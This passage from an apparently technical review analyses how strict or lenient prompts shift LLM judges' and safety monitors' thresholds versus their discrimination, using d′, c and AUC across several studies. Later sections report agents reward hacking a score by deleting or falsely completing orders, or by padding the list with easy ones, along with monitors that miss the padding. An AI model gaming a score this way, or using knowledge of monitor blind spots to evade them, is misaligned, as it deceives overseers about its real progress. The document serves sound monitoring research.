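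Part of the problem is that temperature changed the answers themselves, so the analysis had to separate correct answers from incorrect ones in a different set at each setting. Temperature also spread out the log-probabilities used as evidence. A comparison of two prompts can avoid the first problem by giving the monitor the same finished work under both.

Cacioli also tried "liberal" and "conservative" system prompts. The conservative one lowered d_a by 0.11 to 0.25 and made the two instruction-trained models refuse 8% to 11% of the questions. The drop in d_a is weak evidence that the wording harmed discrimination, because the formula printed in the study multiplies z(H), rather than z(F), by the slope. If Cacioli computed d_a that way, its value would change as the threshold moved along a single ROC curve. The AUC results don't depend on that formula. Refusals are also hard to score, because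 a monitor that declines to give a verdict has neither flagged the case nor passed it. Experimenters should report refusals separately and decide in advance how to count them.

### Comparing the order of the scores

Monitors that give scores allow a simpler test that needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions. An ROC curve depends only on how a monitor ranks the cases, so it stays the same if strict wording raises every score but leaves the order intact.

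Suppose a judge gives four good cases suspicion ratings of 1, 2, 4 and 6, and four bad cases ratings of 3, 5, 7 and 8. The bad case has the higher rating in 13 of the 16 pairs of one good and one bad case, so the AUC is 0.81. With a cut-off at 6, the judge flags two bad cases and one good one. A strict prompt then adds 2 points to every rating. The same cut-off now flags three bad cases and two good ones, but the AUC is still 0.81. The operator could have got the same verdicts by keeping the old prompt and lowering the cut-off to 4.

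The scores don't have to rise equally, as long as no case overtakes another. The experimenter has the monitor score the same cases under both prompts, compares the two AUCs, and checks how much the order has changed. The last check is needed because a new prompt could move some bad cases up and others down without changing the AUC. The monitor would then catch different faults, which an operator would want to know even though neither prompt is better overall.

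A ceiling on the rating scale can make the test misleading. If the strict prompt in the example had added 4 points to each rating on a scale that stops at 10, the highest-rated good case would have tied with the two highest-rated bad ones. Counting each tie as half a win, the AUC would fall to 0.75. The judge might still have been able to tell these cases apart, but it could not have shown the difference on that scale. Using finer scores or averaging several ratings of the same case reduces this problem.

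Coarse scales also distort the AUC because the usual method joins the measured points with straight lines, which cuts off slivers of the area under the curve. The size of the slivers depends on where the points lie, and the points move with the threshold. In simulations by Levi and colleagues using a six-level scale, a large threshold shift produced false differences in AUC in nearly every experiment once the samples were large.

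Two curves can also cross and have the same area under them. So an operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of good cases should compare the hit rates of the two prompts at that false-alarm rate, setting the cut-off separately for each prompt.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a model from educational testing that separates the two changes for judges that give ratings. It assumes that each piece of work *j* has a hidden quality θ, and that under prompt *p* the probability of a rating of at least *k* is:

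P(rating ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_p(θ_j − β_pk)))

The parameter α measures how sharply ratings respond to quality under a given prompt, and the β values set how much quality each rating requires. A prompt that changed only strictness would move the β values and leave α unchanged. However, the statistical model infers the hidden quality from the judge's own ratings. A judge that consistently rewarded long answers could get a high α without being able to recognise good ones, so this method does not replace an answer key.

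### How many cases a test needs

Changes in d′ are harder to detect than changes in c. The formula for d′ is z(H) − z(F), and the formula for c is −½[z(H) + z(F)]. Hits and false alarms come from separate sets of cases, so the estimates of z(H) and z(F) are independent, and their sum and difference have the same variance. The factor of ½ therefore gives c half the standard error of d′, and the same ratio holds for changes in the two measures.

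The variance of z(H) is approximately H(1 − H)/(*n*φ²), where *n* is the number of bad cases and φ is the height of the normal curve at z(H). The same formula gives the variance of z(F), with F in place of H and *n* as the number of good cases. With a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, each variance is about 2.27/*n*. The table shows how many cases of each kind, good and bad, each prompt needs for an 80% chance of detecting a change at the 5% significance level.

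| Size of change | Cases of each kind to detect it in d′ | Cases of each kind to detect it in c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7,100 | 1,800 |
| 0.2 | 1,800 | 450 |
| 0.5 | 290 | 70 |

An increase of 0.2 in d′ is worth detecting because it would raise this monitor's hit rate from 84% to about 88% at a false-alarm rate of 16%. But a test with 200 good and 200 bad cases per prompt can reliably detect a change in d′ only if it is at least about 0.6, while it can detect a change in c of about 0.3. Small experiments will therefore tend to show a change in threshold but not in discrimination, even when the wording changed both.

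Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested whether an earlier round of checking and repair, left in a model's context, changes how the model judges the next mathematical solution. Across 15 combinations of model and wording, the change in threshold (c) was statistically significant in 13 and the change in discrimination (d′) in none. But the estimated change in d′ was positive in 13 of the 15, and the median ratio of the c change to the d′ change was only 1.85. Mazaheri and Mazaheri conclude that discrimination may have improved, but by too little for their design to detect.

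To show that discrimination has stayed the same, an experimenter has to choose an equivalence margin in advance, the largest change that would be too small to matter. The result supports "no meaningful change" only if the whole confidence interval for the change lies within that margin. If the margin is 0.2 in d′ and the true change is zero, the experiment needs about 1,950 cases of each kind per prompt to have an 80% chance that a 90% interval will fall within the margin. Cacioli's AUC margin of 0.016 was similar, since a d′ change of 0.2 near a d′ of 2 changes AUC by about 0.02.

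These numbers apply when each prompt is tested on separate cases. Testing both prompts on the same cases reduces the number needed, because a case that is hard under one prompt is usually hard under the other. If the verdicts under the two prompts have a correlation of 0.7, about 540 cases of each kind are enough to detect a d′ change of 0.2. Running 500 cases eight times each makes the scores for those 500 more precise, but it isn't equivalent to testing 4,000 independent cases.

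### A minimum design

A useful experiment includes enough good cases and enough bad cases to detect the change being studied. It tests every prompt on the same cases and has the monitor give each case a graded score. If the monitor can return only a verdict, the share of repeated runs in which it flags a case can be used as a rough score.

The experiment should also try several wordings of each instruction. Mazaheri and Mazaheri used five and found more than once that the wording they had chosen in advance was unrepresentative. One effect was significant on only one of three models with the first wording, but in 12 of the 15 model-wording combinations across all five. With only one wording per instruction, the experimenter can't tell whether a difference came from the instruction's strictness or its particular phrasing.

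Some of the wordings should reverse the question, so that the same answer word doesn't always mean a flag. Dong and colleagues did this in their study of tool use by also asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. In four of the 16 models they tested, most of the apparent reluctance to act came from a preference for the word "No". The other 12 were still reluctant after the researchers removed this preference from the estimate.

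Repeat runs are necessary because a monitor may change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same. *JudgeSense* (2026) compares how often a judge gives the same verdict under two equivalent wordings with how often it does so when the same wording is run twice. If the figures were 90% and 94%, most of the disagreement between wordings would be random variation between runs. Raw agreement can be misleading for a judge that nearly always gives the same answer, so *JudgeSense* also reports agreement corrected for chance.

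*A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion* confirms that an unsteady cut-off lowers measured discrimination, so the experimenter should also average the scores from several runs of each case. If the new prompt's advantage disappears after averaging, it probably came from steadier scores.

The log-linear correction handles hit and false-alarm rates of exactly 0 or 1 by adding half a case to each cell, so the hit rate becomes (hits + 0.5)/(bad cases + 1). Experimenters should apply it to every condition, including those with no extreme rates, because otherwise the correction itself creates a difference between prompts. It makes d′ calculable but adds no information about the monitor. If one prompt catches 19 of 20 bad cases and another catches all 20, with the same false-alarm rate, their corrected d′ values differ by 0.52 because of a single case.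 A perfect score also gives a corrected z(H) of 1.98 with 20 bad cases but 2.81 with 200, so d′ values from test sets of different sizes aren't comparable. When a monitor scores close to 100%, testing it on harder cases will reveal more about its discrimination than any correction.

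## What happens when an LLM judge is told to be strict or lenient?

Telling an LLM judge to be strict or lenient changes its verdicts, sometimes most of them. It is less clear whether this also changes how well the judge separates good work from bad, because most of the experiments recorded only part of the data that the minimum design requires.

In 2024, Kamoi and colleagues published ReaLMistake, a benchmark of mistakes that experts had found in answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2. They used it to test error detectors built on 12 language models, and even the best detectors missed many mistakes that people caught. Small changes to the prompt altered the results, but the researchers struggled to find any that improved them. Newer experiments use much stronger models and vary how strict the judge is told to be.

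### Warnings about rare errors and costly false alarms

Mazaheri and Mazaheri used explicit instructions to choose models for their study of earlier checking and repair. They gave each of five models mathematical solutions that people had verified as correct, and measured how often it reported an error. In their leniency instruction, they told the model that such solutions very rarely contain subtle errors, and that reviewers are criticized far more for reporting a harmless error than for missing a real one. Swets, Tanner and Birdsall moved their observers' cut-off in 1961 by actually changing these two factors, the frequency of targets and the penalty for mistakes, whereas Mazaheri and Mazaheri only described them to the models.

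| Model | False-alarm rate in the main experiment | Change with the leniency instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 69% | −13.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19% | −4.1 points |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23% | −1.8 points |

The confidence interval for the last model just includes zero. Ministral had the most room to change because it already flagged over two thirds of correct solutions, but this explains only part of the gap, since the three shifts still differ when converted to z (about 0.37, 0.17 and 0.06 standard deviations).

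The third model responded more to the strictness instruction, which raised its false alarms by 12.3 points. The control, a plain restatement, raised them by 6.8 points, so the demand for strictness may account for less than half of the increase. Two Gemma models did not respond measurably to any of the three wordings, and Mazaheri and Mazaheri excluded them from the main analysis. The main results therefore describe only models known to respond to framing, and an operator's own model may not respond to it.

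These results can't show a change in discrimination, because the screening test contained no faulty solutions. In the main experiment, which did include them, Ministral flagged 96.9% of the faulty solutions and 69.1% of the correct ones, a d′ of about 1.37. If the leniency instruction cut its false-alarm rate to 55.2% without changing d′, its hit rate would fall to about 93.3%. The instruction would have improved discrimination if the hit rate were higher than that, and worsened it if the rate were lower.

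### When a stricter policy changes the right answer

Judges that check the behaviour of AI agents usually work from a written safety policy, and an operator can make them stricter by rewriting it. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judges a policy and a record of an agent's actions, and asked whether the behaviour was safe or unsafe. They wrote two policies covering the same risks, a strict one with phrases such as "any violation" and a lenient one with phrases such as "clear and significant violations". Each judge assessed the same 200 records under both policies.

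| Judge | Verdicts that changed | Unsafe to safe | Safe to unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 141 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 122 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | 118 | 0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 35.0% | 70 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 64 | 0 |

All but one of the 516 changes went in the expected direction, as would happen if each judge ranked the records by suspiciousness and the lenient policy only moved the cut-off. Finding only one reverse change is surprising because some judges are inconsistent. GPT-5.6-sol gave different verdicts 6.3% of the time when it read the same record twice under the same policy. This inconsistency probably affects mainly borderline records, which the lenient policy clears.

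However, a judge that applied both policies perfectly would produce the same one-way pattern. Behaviour that breaks the strict policy may comply with the lenient one, in which case the judge should change its verdict.

The records come from ASSEBench, a benchmark that gives each record two human labels, one by a strict standard and one by a lenient standard. The two labels differ for about 10% of the benchmark, but Weng and colleagues chose their 300-record sample so that these cases made up half of it.

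Having two sets of labels can lead to errors. Suppose a test has 50 records that are unsafe by both standards, 50 that are safe by both, and 100 that are unsafe only by the strict standard. A judge follows whichever policy it is given and gets 90% of the verdicts right in each group.

| Policy the judge received | Labels used to score it | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
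| Strict | Strict | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Lenient | Lenient | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Lenient | Strict | 37% | 10% | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Strict | Lenient | 90% | 63% | 0.94 | −0.81 |

The judge followed both policies equally well, so d′ and c stay the same when each policy's verdicts are scored against that policy's labels, even though half the verdicts change. An experimenter who scored both policies against the strict labels would wrongly conclude that the lenient policy had ruined the judge's discrimination. If the labels differed for only 10% of the records, as in the full benchmark, the error would be smaller, but d′ would still appear to fall from 2.56 to about 1.97.

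The labels can also be used to estimate roughly how many verdicts should have changed. If the 200 records in the switching test had the same half-and-half mix as the larger sample, about 100 had labels that differed. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 141 verdicts, so at least 41 of its changes were on records whose label stayed the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 64, so it kept the same verdict on at least 36 records whose label changed. These counts show that a judge can shift in the right direction but change too many or too few verdicts. They don't prove that either judge was wrong, because the people who labelled the benchmark used their own standards, not these two policies.

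Weng and colleagues also reworded a policy without changing its meaning, and three annotators had to agree that each rewrite was equivalent. After subtracting the judge's ordinary inconsistency, the rewrites changed an average of 1.1% to 7.6% of verdicts for the four smaller judges. The largest single effect was on Gemini-3-Flash, which changed 10.4% of its verdicts when a rewrite altered only the sentence structure, such as the order of clauses. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 9.1% when a rewrite moved the policy's exceptions to a section at the front. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers and committee notes changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe.

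For every judge Weng and colleagues tested, switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed at least four times as many readable verdicts as rewording the policy without changing its meaning did on average. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that judges respond to real and meaningless policy changes "with comparable strength". GPT-5.6-sol, the most capable of the five, changed 59% of its verdicts when the policy switched from strict to lenient, but did not respond to the rewording beyond its ordinary inconsistency. The results do support the weaker conclusion that an operator who edits a policy for clarity may accidentally change some of the smaller judges' verdicts.

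Tone also seems to matter less than one might expect. Changing only "must not" to "should avoid" in the policy changed at most 6.1% of verdicts beyond the judge's ordinary inconsistency. The much larger shifts probably came from specifying how serious a violation had to be.

### Longer prompts and the two kinds of error

A prompt can make a judge stricter without containing an instruction to be strict. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested 60 judge designs, combining ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge read 600 difficult questions, each with an answer written by Gemini 3.1 Pro and the verified correct answer, and decided whether Gemini's answer was right. The shortest prompt gave a minimal instruction, while the longest added rules, a procedure and 14 worked examples.

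Accuracy averaged 96.5% and hardly depended on the prompt, but the kind of mistake did. Lenient errors, in which a judge approved a wrong answer, made up 81.3% of errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. Multiplying these shares by the number of errors shows where the difference came from. Each row covers about 12,000 verdicts.

| Prompt | Wrong answers approved | Right answers rejected | All errors |
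|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 330 | 76 | 406 |
| Middle | 283 | 103 | 386 |
| Longest | 249 | 226 | 475 |

With the longest prompt, the judge made about a quarter fewer lenient errors but three times as many strict ones. The share of errors that were lenient therefore fell more because of new false alarms than because of extra hits.

Calculating d′ also requires knowing how many of the 600 answers were wrong, but the result depends little on that number. If anywhere from 30% to 70% were wrong, the longest prompt lowers c by about 0.3 and d′ by 0.3 to 0.4 compared with the shortest, pooled across all the models. At face value, the extra detail made the judges stricter and slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

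The apparent loss of discrimination may come from the answer key. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the truth when at least 90% of the 60 designs agreed about an answer, and resolved only the other 47 answers by hand. Of the 150 additional right answers that the longest prompt rejected, 125 were ones on which nearly all the designs agreed. Only a third of the designs used the longest prompt, so if a few of them rejected an answer that the others approved, those rejections counted as errors.

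The longest prompt also defines a correct answer differently. It tells the judge to reject an answer whose reasoning contains a critical error, even if the final result looks plausible. Some of the judge's "false alarms" under this prompt could therefore be correct applications of a rule missing from the shorter prompt, as with the untidy code in the earlier example.

On the 47 answers that people resolved, the judges made fewer errors overall with the longest prompt, 316 compared with 359. They approved 68 fewer wrong answers but rejected 25 more right ones. The judges had been approving far too many of these answers, so a stricter threshold could produce that gain without better discrimination.

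Reasoning effort made almost no difference. Accuracy was 96.5% at the default setting and 96.4% at the low one, and the share of errors that were lenient was 69.2% and 66.9%. These judges had the verified answer and mostly needed to compare it with Gemini's, so the result may not contradict the expectation that longer reasoning raises d′. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri turned reasoning on for a task with no reference answer, Qwen3.6-27B's false alarms fell from 18.5% to 6.3%.

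The choice of model affected the balance of errors more than the prompt did. Lenient errors made up 41% of errors for GPT-5.6 Terra and 97% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which may have favoured answers from another Gemini model. An operator who replaces the model behind a judge could move its threshold further than any of these prompts did, and would need to measure the false-alarm rate again.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also report one result that looks more like better discrimination. They had the same ten models rate the toxicity of 521 sentences on a seven-point scale and compared each rating with the average of 15 people's ratings of that sentence. The average error per sentence fell from 0.68 points with the shortest prompt to 0.50 with the longest, which described every point on the scale and gave examples. Agreement with people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement), rose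 from 0.910 to 0.941.

Much of this gain came on one of the four rating scales, which ran from −3 to 3. On that scale, judges rated sentences as too toxic, probably because they took zero to mean "neutral" instead of the middle of the range, and the longer prompt corrected the misunderstanding. Rating every sentence half a point too high reduces agreement with people but, like lowering a threshold, doesn't change the order of the sentences. The error on individual sentences fell by more than the average bias did, so the order may also have improved, but confirming that would require comparing the rankings.

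Extra detail made almost no difference for sentiment ratings, on which people agreed more. This fits the prediction that a written definition helps most when the judge and the operator start with different definitions.

### Personas and unchanged accuracy

Operators often ask for strictness by giving the judge a character to play. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested this on small models with up to 14 billion parameters. The judges saw a question, a reference answer and a student model's solution, and decided whether the solution was correct. They either answered within ten tokens (word fragments) or first reasoned for up to 8,192 tokens. Each accuracy in the table comes from 64,824 verdicts.

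| Judge | Token limit | No persona | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 10 | 86.8% | 86.7% | 76.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8,192 | 83.7% | 78.3% | 81.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 10 | 88.2% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | 8,192 | 87.6% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10 | 87.6% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10 | 89.5% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| Phi-4 | 10 | 89.6% | 89.8% | 89.3% |

The lenient persona lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy by about 10 points when the model answered quickly, and the strict persona lowered Phi-4-mini's by about 12 when the model reasoned first. Laddha and colleagues suggest that the lenient persona, which calls for partial credit, led LLaMA to accept wrong answers, and the strict one led Phi-4-mini to reject correct answers. Both explanations are plausible, but we can't confirm them from accuracy.

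The fall from 86.8% to 76.6% could come from either a shifted threshold or weaker discrimination. If we assume for simplicity that half the solutions were wrong and that LLaMA began with a neutral threshold, its d′ would have started at 2.23. Raising c from 0 to 1 would then produce the whole loss with no change in discrimination, but so would a fall in d′ to 1.45 with no change in threshold. An operator could reverse a threshold shift by changing the wording back or adjusting a cut-off, but no cut-off would restore lost discrimination.

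Stable accuracy also doesn't show that a persona had no effect, because a judge can be equally accurate at different thresholds. The monitor in the earlier example was right 81% of the time at both its strict and its lenient setting. Laddha and colleagues describe the best judges as resistant to manipulation because their accuracy barely changed, but those judges' thresholds could still have shifted. For Qwen3-14B, a large shift would have gone unnoticed only if the two personas' effects on accuracy balanced very closely, so its threshold may well have been stable. The rates of each type of error would settle the question.

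When Qwen3-4B answered quickly, the strict persona raised its accuracy by 1.5 points and the lenient one by 2.1. Under the standard model, at most one of them should have helped if they had pushed its threshold in opposite directions. Either both moved the threshold the same way, or the added text helped Qwen3-4B do the task for some reason unrelated to strictness. The second explanation is more likely because all four of the other personas, which included "logic" and "safety", also raised its accuracy.

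Laddha and colleagues also suggest that long reasoning can make a judge more vulnerable to a persona, because the persona has more text to influence. Phi-4-mini's results fit this, as its range across the six personas grew from 1.1 to 11.7 points, but LLaMA-3.1-8B's range shrank from 10.5 to 6.2.

### Instructions about when to call a tie

Some LLM judges compare two answers and choose the better one, and they can be told how large a difference must be before they choose. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) told judges to choose an answer only if it had a material advantage and otherwise to call a tie. They call this instruction "strict", but this report calls it "tie-favouring" because it raises the threshold and makes the judge report fewer differences.

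In the first version of their work, from June 2026, Usami and colleagues wrote answers containing zero to five required elements and showed them in pairs to Qwen2.5-32B. With the tie-favouring instruction, the judge stopped choosing between equally complete answers. It also called many ties when one answer had a single extra element, but still recognised a difference of five elements. They concluded that prompting "moves the criterion, not the resolution", where resolution means discrimination.

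The revised version keeps the measurements but drops the conclusion. Usami and colleagues now accept that the tie-favouring test cannot show that discrimination stayed the same. The test covered only differences of zero, one and five elements in a single model. A difference of five is so obvious that a judge could lose a good deal of discrimination and still recognise it, and the other two points are too few to trace how detection rises with the size of the difference.

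The revision adds experiments on 102 pairs of answers from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark that records which answer is better. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, which gave 204 verdicts per prompt.

The verdicts allow a rough separation of the two changes. Suppose the judge's impression of how much better one answer is varies normally around the true difference, *m*, with a standard deviation of 1. It chooses an answer when the impression exceeds a margin, *k*, in that answer's favour, and otherwise calls a tie. If *p* is the share of verdicts for the better answer and *q* the share for the worse one, then:

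*m* = ½ [z(*p*) − z(*q*)]

*k* = −½ [z(*p*) + z(*q*)]

These are the formulas for d′ and c in another form, with *m* equal to half of d′. Applied to the published counts, leaving out one unreadable verdict, they give:

| Judge | Prompt | Better answer | Tie | Worse answer | *m* | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Tie-favouring | 120 | 67 | 16 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
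| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 178 | 3 | 23 | 1.18 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Tie-favouring | 162 | 14 | 28 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3.8 | Neutral | 185 | 1 | 18 | 1.34 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3.8 | Tie-favouring | 183 | 2 | 19 | 1.29 | 0.03 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Neutral | 182 | 12 | 10 | 1.45 | 0.21 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Tie-favouring | 177 | 15 | 12 | 1.34 | 0.22 |

For Qwen2.5-32B, the instruction mainly widened the margin. The judge made 19 fewer wrong choices, but also 48 fewer correct ones. Qwen3.6-35B made more wrong choices as well as more ties, which a wider margin alone can't explain. The estimate of *m* fell for all four judges, so the instruction may have slightly harmed discrimination. However, none of these falls is larger than about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the two prompts as separate samples. The four judges also aren't independent pieces of evidence, because they all read the same pairs. Usami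 and colleagues say that the counts do not identify a change in either threshold or resolution.

A single margin is also too simple a model of Qwen2.5-32B's behaviour. Under the tie-favouring instruction, its success rate fell from 87% to 46% in one display order but only from 78% to 72% in the other. The instruction interacted with the judge's tendency to favour a position, so averaging the two orders hides this difference.

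The instruction hardly affected the newer judges, Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss-120b, on these pairs. In another test with simple programs, where exhaustive checks had established which version was correct, it changed the average success of three models by about one point at most. But it did affect another newer model, Qwen3.5-35B. In a larger test of 485 pairs, that model's success fell from 86% to 80% overall, and from 59% to 38% on pairs that tested whether an answer had followed precise instructions. An operator who saw only the overall figure would not know that the judge had stopped choosing between answers on some of these pairs.

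### Where the evidence stops

The experiments show that an instruction can change which mistakes a judge makes, and that the size of the change depends heavily on the model. But they use different kinds of instruction. Telling a judge how serious false alarms are is a request to move its cut-off, while a new policy, a rule about flawed reasoning or a promise of partial credit also changes what counts as a fault, so a change in measured d′ means something different in each case.

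Most of the comparisons also use a single wording for each level of strictness. The phrasing alone could matter, since the plain restatement raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's false alarms by 6.8 points.

Existing data could supply part of the missing evidence. Weng and colleagues have verdicts on records with two sets of human labels, and Laddha and colleagues have verdicts with an independent answer key. Counting hits and false alarms under each instruction would test discrimination in both studies without rerunning the judges. The screening test by Mazaheri and Mazaheri would need new runs on faulty solutions, and the comparison by Vaugrante and Hagendorff would need an answer key independent of the judges being scored.

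## Does rewriting the prompt help a monitor that looks for cheating or faulty code?

An AI agent working towards a score can sometimes raise it without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. The honest agents that are hardest for a monitor to tell apart from reward hackers are those that tried and failed, since their scores can also be higher than their work deserves. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a test in which reward hacking and honest failure are both common, and recorded hits and false alarms under two prompts. These counts are enough to calculate d′ and c, whereas most of the experiments on LLM judges did not provide enough data to do so.

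### Cheating and honest failure with the same score

The agent has to match orders with delivery records. For each of four required orders, it records how much arrived, cites the evidence and marks the order complete. It is shown a score, the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can raise this score without doing the work by removing an unfinished order from the list or by marking an order complete without citing a valid record for it.

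In an illustration with six orders, three agents score 100% with only three orders right. One recorded all six and made honest mistakes in three. Another did three but marked all six complete. The last did three and removed the other three from the list. Kezendirane replays each agent's actions in a fresh copy of the environment, undoes any suspicious step in the final state, and recalculates the score. This lowers the two cheats' scores to 50%, while the honest agent's score stays at 100%. The labels describe what the agent did, so they can't separate deliberate cheating from confusion.

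A small agent, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, attempted the task 60 times without encouragement to cheat. It tried one of the two tricks in 14 attempts and failed honestly in 35. In 29 of the honest failures, its score was higher than its real progress, so those 29 make the fairest comparison with cheating.

Each monitor read the agent's full log, with a list of the changes each action made, and returned a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more counted as a flag. There were two main prompts, v3 and v5. The v3 prompt defined manipulation as exactly the two tricks above, listed honest mistakes that do not count as manipulation, and made the monitor fill in a checklist before scoring. The v5 prompt had the monitor judge separately whether the agent had finished the task and whether it had manipulated the score. It defined manipulation more broadly, as any action that raises the visible score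 without corresponding progress, and gave the two tricks as examples.

Kezendirane set the criteria for success before running the studies. To succeed, a monitor had to reach an AUC of at least 0.70 for separating exploits from the 29 inflated failures, and flag no more than 20% of all honest failures. For v5 to count as better than v3, it had to cut the false alarm rate on honest failures by at least 10 percentage points and lower the hit rate by no more than 20 points.

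### The same rewrite on two models

The table compares Llama 3.1 8B as a monitor with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a more capable Google model given the same inputs. d′ and c were calculated from the 14 exploits and 29 inflated failures, with the log-linear correction.

| Monitor | Prompt | Exploits flagged (of 14) | Inflated failures flagged (of 29) | All honest failures flagged (of 35) | d′ | c | AUC |
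|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | v3 | 13 | 15 | 20 | 1.24 | −0.66 | 0.70 |
| Llama 8B | v5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.60 | 1.33 | 0.64 |
| Gemini | v3 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1.48 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Gemini | v5 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1.99 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

For Llama, switching from v3 to v5 raised c by about two standard deviations. The false-alarm rate on honest failures fell by 57 points, but the hit rate fell by 64, so v5 failed the test for an improvement. An operator who had read both prompts could hardly have predicted the drop in flags, because v3 has the narrower definition and should have produced fewer. On Gemini, the same rewrite raised hits instead, from six to nine, though a difference of three exploits may be chance.

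With v5, Llama's d′ rose but its AUC fell, so whether discrimination improved depends on the measure. The rise in d′ depends on v5 having raised no false alarms on the good cases. A single false alarm would have lowered its d′ from 1.60 to 1.12, below the value for v3. If we treat the two prompts as separate samples, the standard error of the difference in d′ is about 0.85, more than twice the difference. Unequal spreads could also produce a rise like this without any change in discrimination.

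The fall in AUC is no more reliable. v5's AUC of 0.64 equals its balanced accuracy, as it would if the scores contained no information beyond the verdict. It too can therefore change with the threshold. The change in c is more than four standard errors, so the data clearly show that the threshold shifted, but they don't settle whether discrimination changed.

Gemini's scores under v3 separated exploits from honest failures better than its verdicts did. The verdicts alone would give an AUC of 0.70, but the scores gave 0.84, so many of the exploits it passed must still have scored higher than most of the honest failures. A cut-off below 0.5 would probably have caught more of these exploits while flagging few more honest failures.

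A still smaller monitor, Llama 3.2 3B, shows how little d′ means in samples of this size. With v5 it flagged nothing, yet the correction gives it a d′ of 0.29, only because the test had more good cases than bad ones.

Kezendirane also tested the monitors without the list of changes. Adding the list to v3 raised Llama's hits from 10 to 13 and its false alarms on honest failures from 10 to 20. Measured against all 35 failures, d′ barely changed, from 1.07 to 1.11, while c fell from 0.01 to −0.73. The list should have helped Llama discriminate, but it acted like an instruction to be strict. For Gemini, the list lowered hits from 10 to 6 with v3 and from 11 to 9 with v5, and did not raise false alarms.

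Llama's threshold under v5 also changed when the cases changed. The monitor had flagged none of 35 honest failures, but in a later study with a different agent and an easier version of the task, it flagged 48 of 162, as well as 29 of 113 honest successes. Almost all the failures in that study had scores below the agent's real progress, because the agent hadn't marked finished work as complete, so the monitor wasn't reacting to inflated scores.

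### An exploit that the prompts do not name

An agent can also raise its score by adding irrelevant orders to the list and completing those. If it has finished two of four required orders, adding and completing two easy ones raises its score from 50% to 67%. Kezendirane calls this scope padding and left it out of every prompt to see how the monitors would handle something new.

Gemini flagged none of five scripted examples, and then none of 25 in a replication, whichever prompt and evidence it received. It had usually noticed the extra work on orders outside the task, which 82 of its 100 explanations in the replication mentioned. Passing these cases was correct under v3, which counts only two forms of behavior as manipulation. But v5 defines manipulation by its effect on the score, and Gemini still concluded in one case that the agent "did not manipulate the score".

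A lower cut-off would not have solved this. In the first five examples, Gemini never gave a suspicion score above 0.10. In the replication, with v5 and the plain log, it flagged seven of 25 honest failures and none of the padding, so on these cases it flagged honest failures more often than padding. The broader definition should have brought the monitor's definition of a fault closer to the operator's. But to apply it, Gemini had to work out how extra orders change a fraction, and it apparently did not.

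Llama did better by accident. With v3 and the plain log, it flagged all 25 padded episodes and none of 25 honest failures, but all 25 explanations were false because they described the agent removing required orders. It seems to have reacted to any change in the list and treated an addition as a removal. An operator might still use such a monitor as an alarm, but a reviewer who relied on its explanation would look for a removal that never happened. The examples all came from one script, so the monitor may not do as well on padding that looks different.

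### Two ways of demanding evidence

Some monitors read an agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought, instead of its actions. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, used one to watch a model learning to solve mathematics problems. Their answer checker was deliberately flawed and accepted any negative number as correct. When they tried Llama 3.1 8B as the monitor, it flagged 53.1% of the honest reasoning.

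Anwar and colleagues rewrote the monitor's prompt to require "clear positive evidence" of exploitation in the reasoning, and the false-alarm rate dropped to 13.4%. They give no hit rate for the test set of 500 hacks and 500 honest solutions, so the improvement could be a threshold shift. For example, if the monitor caught 95% of the hacks with the old prompt, it would catch only 68% at the new false-alarm rate with the same discrimination.

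The new prompt may have improved the monitor's ability to tell hacking from legitimate work, because it did more than raise the standard of proof. It also described the flaw in the checker and listed ordinary techniques, such as factoring an equation, that do not count as hacking. However, the 13.4% may be optimistic because it was measured on the same 1,000 examples used to tune the prompt.

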